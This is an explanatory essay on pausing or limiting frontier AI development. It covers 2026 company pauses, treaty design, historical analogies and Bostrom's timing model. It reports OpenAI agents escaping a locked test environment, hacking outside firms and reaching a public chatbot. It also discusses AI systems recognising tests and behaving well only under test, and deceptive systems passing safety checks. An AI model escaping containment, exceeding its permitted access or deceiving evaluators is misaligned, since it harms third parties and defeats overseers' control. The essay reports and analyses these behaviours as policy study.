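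The evaluators may also have less power than Amodei's plan implies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and decide whether the reports were good enough. He adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### A proposed yardstick

On the day Amodei published his sequel, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved, according to A News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To cross the lowest threshold, a company would mainly have to show that it could reliably monitor its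 models.

The proposed thresholds would be based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, meaning it is about as uncertain as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

This is the most measurable test in any of these proposals, but it has serious weaknesses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. He also says perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman also leave open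 who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and more pauses followed.

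| Company | What it paused | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Resumed after about two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Apparently over by November 30; no end date reported |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The first stage of training for new frontier models | Set at six weeks |

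In mid-September, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the August restart date.

OpenAI began the September pause after further security incidents. One of its agents had reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company therefore both set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it. On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote about the pause as something in the past.

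Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom. The company kept doing other research during the delay. Lifland's model predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, until a new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outside body had to approve the change. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company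 would make that judgement itself.

These pauses are poor evidence about an international limit because a company can end its own pause without anyone else's consent and has a strong reason to do so. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman said that the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage and that they did not know whether rivals applied comparable standards. An agreement that bound those rivals would reduce the disadvantage of waiting, but it would also give other parties a say in when to resume.

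The companies' pauses also had much smaller goals. Repairing a test environment may take only a few weeks, while Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development.

A joint pause by several companies would be a closer comparison, but none has taken place. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed one with OpenAI's staff in September, but that agreement with rivals might be difficult. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

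### International limits in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits how capable AI may become or how much computing power developers may use to train it. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no such limits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six American technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

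The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi. They also agreed to a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure restricts what either country may build. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House's work with China, mentioning the incident hotline and encouragement of further cooperation, but no limit on development.

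The US and Chinese governments both reacted coolly to Amodei's September essay. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had given Beijing some reason for suspicion, because he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and preserve the American lead (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

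Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause would be a bargaining moratorium, like the one on nuclear testing in 1958, and American officials would have to judge when the talks had failed.

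## Whether a global AI limit would lapse or become permanent

Because no binding international limit on AI exists yet, predictions about how one would end rest on argument and analogy. In 2023, forecasters, activists and others concerned about AI's long-term risks debated whether to pause its development. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, they all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They also disagreed about whether a pause would ever end.

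### The dispute over an endless pause

The argument that a pause would never end starts from the difficulty of proving that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its aims even from people who examine it closely. If companies had to prove that their systems had no hidden aims, they might fail for decades, and governments would keep extending the pause. Nuclear power in Germany is a similar case. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government suspended the country's oldest reactors for three months, then decided to close all of its reactors.

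A long pause could also become more dangerous to end. If chips kept improving while companies were forbidden to train larger models, the companies could train far more powerful ones as soon as the limit ended. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. A government that expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities would have another reason to extend the limit, and each extension would make the jump larger.

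One participant in the debate estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of laws with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a pause that lasts indefinitely. Both figures are guesses, and they are for different outcomes, since a restriction could last fifteen years and then end.

Critics of an indefinite pause argue that keeping one would probably require a world government and mass surveillance, because a country that broke the pause might become enormously rich and training AI might eventually become cheap enough for small groups. Similarly, tax havens persist because each one profits from staying open, even though most governments would gain from closing them.

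People on the other side of the dispute point to American nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s, and no reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. On this account, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build, yet the United States did not become a police state and other industries kept growing. AI research might stall in the same way. If investors and researchers left the field, training methods would also improve more slowly, making a limit easier to enforce.

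The nuclear example shows that a rich country can give up much of a valuable technology under ordinary laws. But Americans could burn coal and gas instead, and countries that kept building reactors gained no power over the United States. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might gain a great deal of power over the others, so the comparison is weakest for cases where countries have a strong incentive to cheat.

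A global AI limit will collapse if it needs mass surveillance to last and governments refuse to impose that surveillance. It can become permanent only if each new generation of leaders continues to believe in it, or if enforcement becomes cheap. AI could make enforcement cheaper, since software can already sift through recordings that people once had to listen to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration but do not expect the ban to last forever. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI or someone would evade the ban (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*). They hope to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that smarter scientists could build superintelligence safely. If that meant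 editing embryos, many countries would have to lift their bans on heritable gene editing before the AI ban could end.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same website, accepts that members may have to use military force against a country determined to press ahead. A threat of war could deter cheating, but it would also give governments a reason not to join.

### Who imposes the pause

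The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading company uses some of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which may take only a few months because the leading companies are nearly level.

A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Campaigners turned the pauses on Antarctic mining and radioactive dumping into bans, which supports his view.

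In his view, an international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because, if tightly enforced, it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Without tight enforcement, work would go on in secret or in the least cooperative countries, so governments would have to risk either permanence or evasion.

Bostrom also describes how officials might repeatedly postpone a launch without ever deciding against it. People often feel immediate drawbacks much more strongly than distant ones, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Repeated delay could also happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent. Healthy, middle-aged officials might sensibly prefer to wait several decades for safer AI, but by then their replacements would also be healthy and middle-aged, with the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries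 that it could happen under an international body with broad discretion over timing.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have given up more technologies than most people remember. They considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. Edward Teller designed a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

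Maas thinks people underestimate how often states decide against a technology. Weapons that governments chose not to pursue get less attention than dangerous new ones. Later observers may also assume that a state gave up a technology because it would never have worked, when the real reason was fear of the risks or a treaty commitment.

One of his examples shows how long a restraint can last without enforcement. For centuries, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Parliament could not have ended this restraint by repealing a law, since no such law existed.

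Many of the other cases are less informative about a limit on AI. For example, governments abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost, whereas an AI limit would have to hold back companies that are eager to continue. Maas himself warns against too much optimism. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considered these features weak or absent in AI. Public dislike of AI has probably grown since he wrote, but AI companies now earn large revenues from each new model.

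Josh Thorsteinson similarly argues against treating the recombinant DNA pause as a model for AI. AI researchers are more numerous and more widely spread than the biologists of 1975, who worked mostly in the United States. The biologists also expected to resume work within months, while he thinks an effective AI pause would need to last much longer. He also points to the Soviet weapons programme, the failed 2023 call for an AI pause and the far greater rewards for building advanced AI. His argument is stronger against a voluntary pause than against one that governments enforce.

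### Five points of comparison

The table compares a limit on training the most powerful AI systems with the main historical cases. The entries are judgements, and some depend on the exact terms of the limit.

| Restraint | Can evidence show when to end it? | Can safety research continue? | Value of the activity | Would others notice a breach? | Does the activity get cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
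| Recombinant DNA | Largely | Partly | Scientific at first, commercial later | Not in a secret laboratory | Yes, quickly |
| Nuclear testing | No, it depends on rivals' decisions | Yes, through simulation | High for the military | Yes, except for very small tests | Slowly |
| Commercial whaling | For whale numbers, but not for ethics | Yes | Low | Yes, unless crews falsify records | Little |
| Antarctic mining | For damage, but not for ownership | Yes | Possibly high, but unproven | Yes for a mine, less so for a survey | Slowly |
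| Reproductive cloning | For safety, but not for ethics | Partly, in animals | Low | Possibly not in a private clinic | Slowly |
| Advanced AI | Only partly | Depends on what the limit covers | Very high | Yes for a huge data centre, less so for a small one | Yes, quickly |

Evidence about AI is harder to interpret than evidence about whales or bacteria, because an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only during it. People who object to superintelligence whatever its risks would also not accept a safety result as a reason to lift the limit, just as opponents of killing whales did not accept the catch formula. Both problems make a permanent limit more likely.

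How negotiators draft the limit will determine whether safety research can continue. Researchers could study existing models under a ban on larger ones, as physicists still study warheads without exploding them. But the most useful safety work may require the systems that the limit forbids, as happened under the early DNA rules. If the limit blocked this work, governments would have to either keep it permanently or lift it without the evidence they had wanted.

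A global AI limit is more likely to collapse early because advanced AI would have both military value and a commercial market. Nuclear tests have only military value, and whaling has only a small market. A government under pressure from both its armed forces and its largest companies might not keep to the limit for long.

The value of winning an AI race depends on whether the winner could control what it built. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues for a moratorium partly because an arms race would endanger the countries leading it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which presents a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, also disputes that national self-interest must lead to a race. American and Chinese leaders would have less reason to break a limit if they believed that neither country could control a superintelligence, but the limit would be fragile if either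 side believed that it alone could.

Breaches of a global AI limit would be fairly easy to detect for now, because the largest AI models require vast data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Better algorithms are harder to detect, because a small team with ordinary computers can develop them and satellites cannot observe them.

### How falling costs would weaken a limit

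The price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. Researchers have also found ways to get the same results from less computation. In image recognition, the amount needed halved about every nine months, according to a very uncertain estimate that critics of an indefinite pause cited in 2023.

If both trends applied to a future AI system, and the price of computation halved every two and a half years, the cost of training a system of given ability would fall by about 70 per cent a year. A system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $250,000 in five years. Progress would probably slow under a limit, because fewer people would work on it. If progress ran at half the speed, the same system would still cost about $5 million in five years.

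None of the restraints in the five main cases has had to withstand decades of costs falling this fast. Recombinant DNA work also became much cheaper, but the pause on it lasted only seven months. Governments could respond by taxing or restricting chips, but the delay might be short. If they made computation ten times as expensive and its price then resumed its usual fall, the price would return to its old level in seven to ten years.

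Falling computing requirements are a particular problem for a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use for training. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every nine months, a training run five years later could match a banned one with about a hundredth of the computing power. Members would have to lower the cap by the same factor to keep the limit equally strict.

Lowering the cap would require agreement, and a minority able to block lifting the limit might also be able to block tightening it. The treaty could then stay in force indefinitely but fail in practice, because companies could lawfully train dangerous systems below its cap.

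The five points favour different outcomes at different stages of a limit's life. In the first years, before governments trusted one another to comply, the high value of AI could cause the limit to collapse. If it survived, it could become hard to lift because evidence of safety was weak and governments had grown used to it. Cheaper training would later make it hard to enforce, whatever the voting rules.

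### Ending dates and renewal votes

A sunset clause is the simplest protection against a limit becoming impossible to lift. Koremenos's work on treaties suggests that it may also make governments more willing to join, because they know they can reconsider after a few years. Bostrom describes a modest limit of this kind, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a finite period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

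If the limit had a fixed end date, companies and governments could buy chips and plan larger models in advance, then all start training on the same day. Rivals would also have less reason to comply as the date approached. The limit could end by accident, as the trade moratoria did.

Automatic renewal, as in the Arctic fishing agreement, would prevent an accidental lapse. But the Arctic rule that a single objection ends the agreement would be dangerous for AI. Requiring a group of members to object together would better protect the limit from a single dissatisfied government, but would also make it harder to end.

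Another option is for the limit to expire unless a supermajority votes to renew it. With 90 members and a two-thirds rule, renewal would need 60 votes, so 31 members could end the limit by withholding theirs. No country could end it alone, but it would lapse without a repeal vote if it lost broad support.

The drawback is that a majority of countries could renew the limit without the countries that have most of the AI capacity. Eighty-eight members could renew it over the objections of the United States and China, and it would be nearly useless if those two then left. Renewal could require the consent of both, but then either could end the limit alone. For AI, the voting rule probably matters less than whether these two governments still want the agreement.

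### Release conditions and the people who judge them

If a limit has measurable release conditions, its end depends on whether the reason for it still holds. In a model from Bostrom's paper, officials repeatedly test a system and launch it only when the results are good enough. They launch earlier than they would with a date chosen in advance if the system keeps passing, and later if it keeps failing. In the model, testing always improves the expected outcome, though only slightly.

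The gain is small partly because the tests are crude. A system is as likely to fail each test as it is to cause a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would almost never pass five tests in a row. But one with a 20 per cent risk would pass all five about 33 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about 59 per cent of the time, so five passes would do little to distinguish between these two.

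Real tests could be better or worse than these. A deceptive system might pass every time, and a company might train its models to pass the test without making them safer. Bostrom also warns that sensible safety criteria could be hard to specify precisely. A strict condition for lifting the limit might never be met, which would make the limit permanent, while a loose one would end it too soon.

Independent assessors could judge evidence that no single score captures. They could also counter the endless postponement that Bostrom describes, if they had to give a verdict by a set date. The whaling commission's scientists unanimously recommended a catch formula, but the governments still had to vote on it. Under an AI treaty, a finding of safety could instead lift the limit unless a supermajority voted to keep it.

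That would give a small group of experts enormous power, and companies and governments would try to influence them. Experts also disagree much more about AI than about whale numbers. Some think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while others consider the danger remote, so whoever chose the assessors might largely determine what they concluded. The assessors would also need a secure budget, which the American ethics board on fetal research lacked.

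### Narrow limits and gradual release

A narrow limit would cover only the most powerful models. *Pause For Thought* reports some agreement on this approach among participants in the 2023 debate. Governments would ban models above a certain scale, while smaller ones would remain legal or go through a regulator. Fewer people would want to end the limit because medicine and business could still benefit from AI. Researchers could also study the smaller models.

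A boundary based on scale becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. Narrow restrictions can also be hard to carry out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic said rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials. The order was therefore broader than a targeted restriction but still did not remove the danger.

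Relaxing the limit in stages would let developers move to more capable systems one step at a time, pausing for testing after each. The NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines in stages as evidence accumulated. This gradual approach would also avoid the sudden jump in AI capabilities that a compute overhang could cause.

Bostrom's account of safety research also supports staging. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a highly capable system directly, making rapid progress for weeks or months and slower but still fast progress for about another year. After that, they would achieve less each year because they would have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours developing such a system quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely.

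His approach works only if developers can build the system without losing control of it. If the danger begins during training or internal testing, a pause before wide release comes too late. Companies that profit from one stage will also lobby for the next, and officials cannot recall a model once others have copied it. If regulators became cautious, any stage could become a permanent limit.

### The two possible errors

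Governments could lift a limit before AI is safe, or keep it after AI has become safe enough. Bostrom tries to compare the two errors by calculating how long people now alive could expect to live. He assumes that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability p, launching immediately is better than never launching when:

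(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. But waiting could be better still, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400. The best wait in years is then:

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], or zero if this is negative

If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives these results:

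| Risk of a launch today | Best wait | Risk at the time of launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | About 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 80% | About 14 years | 19% |

Someone who starts with a higher estimate of the risk should wait longer, but in this version of the model everyone who waits launches once the risk falls to about 19 per cent, because the chance of dying before the launch then outweighs the benefit of another year of research. With a 50 per cent starting risk, people could expect to live about 700 more years if the launch happened now, 910 if it happened in nine years and 40 if it never happened, so on these assumptions never lifting a limit is a far worse error than lifting it too early.

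The result depends heavily on assuming very long lives and counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom's paper leaves future generations for later work and does not recommend a policy. In 2003, he counted all possible future people and reached a very different result. On that view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

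In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes the 2026 paper for leaving out future people. He also argues that most people would reject even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes that risk. Consent would be a fairer basis for the decision than a calculation about lifespans. But as a condition for lifting the limit, it would be even harder to meet than scientific agreement, because no institution can hold a worldwide vote.

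A simpler calculation shows how these disagreements affect the choice of a default rule. Suppose that lifting a limit too early would be nine times as bad as keeping it forever. If governments had to choose between lifting it now and never lifting it, they should lift it only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If lifting it too early would be 99 times as bad, the chance would have to be below 1 per cent. Two people who both put the risk at 5 per cent could therefore disagree about whether the limit should lapse or continue when the evidence is unclear.

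People who think the risk is low, or who care most about people alive today, have reason to prefer a sunset clause, because on their view an accidental lapse would do far less harm than a limit that nobody could remove. Those who think the risk is high, or who give great weight to future generations, have reason to prefer a review clause, because governments can end an unnecessary delay later but cannot reverse extinction. Even so, the harm from delay grows each year, since about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might have saved some of them.
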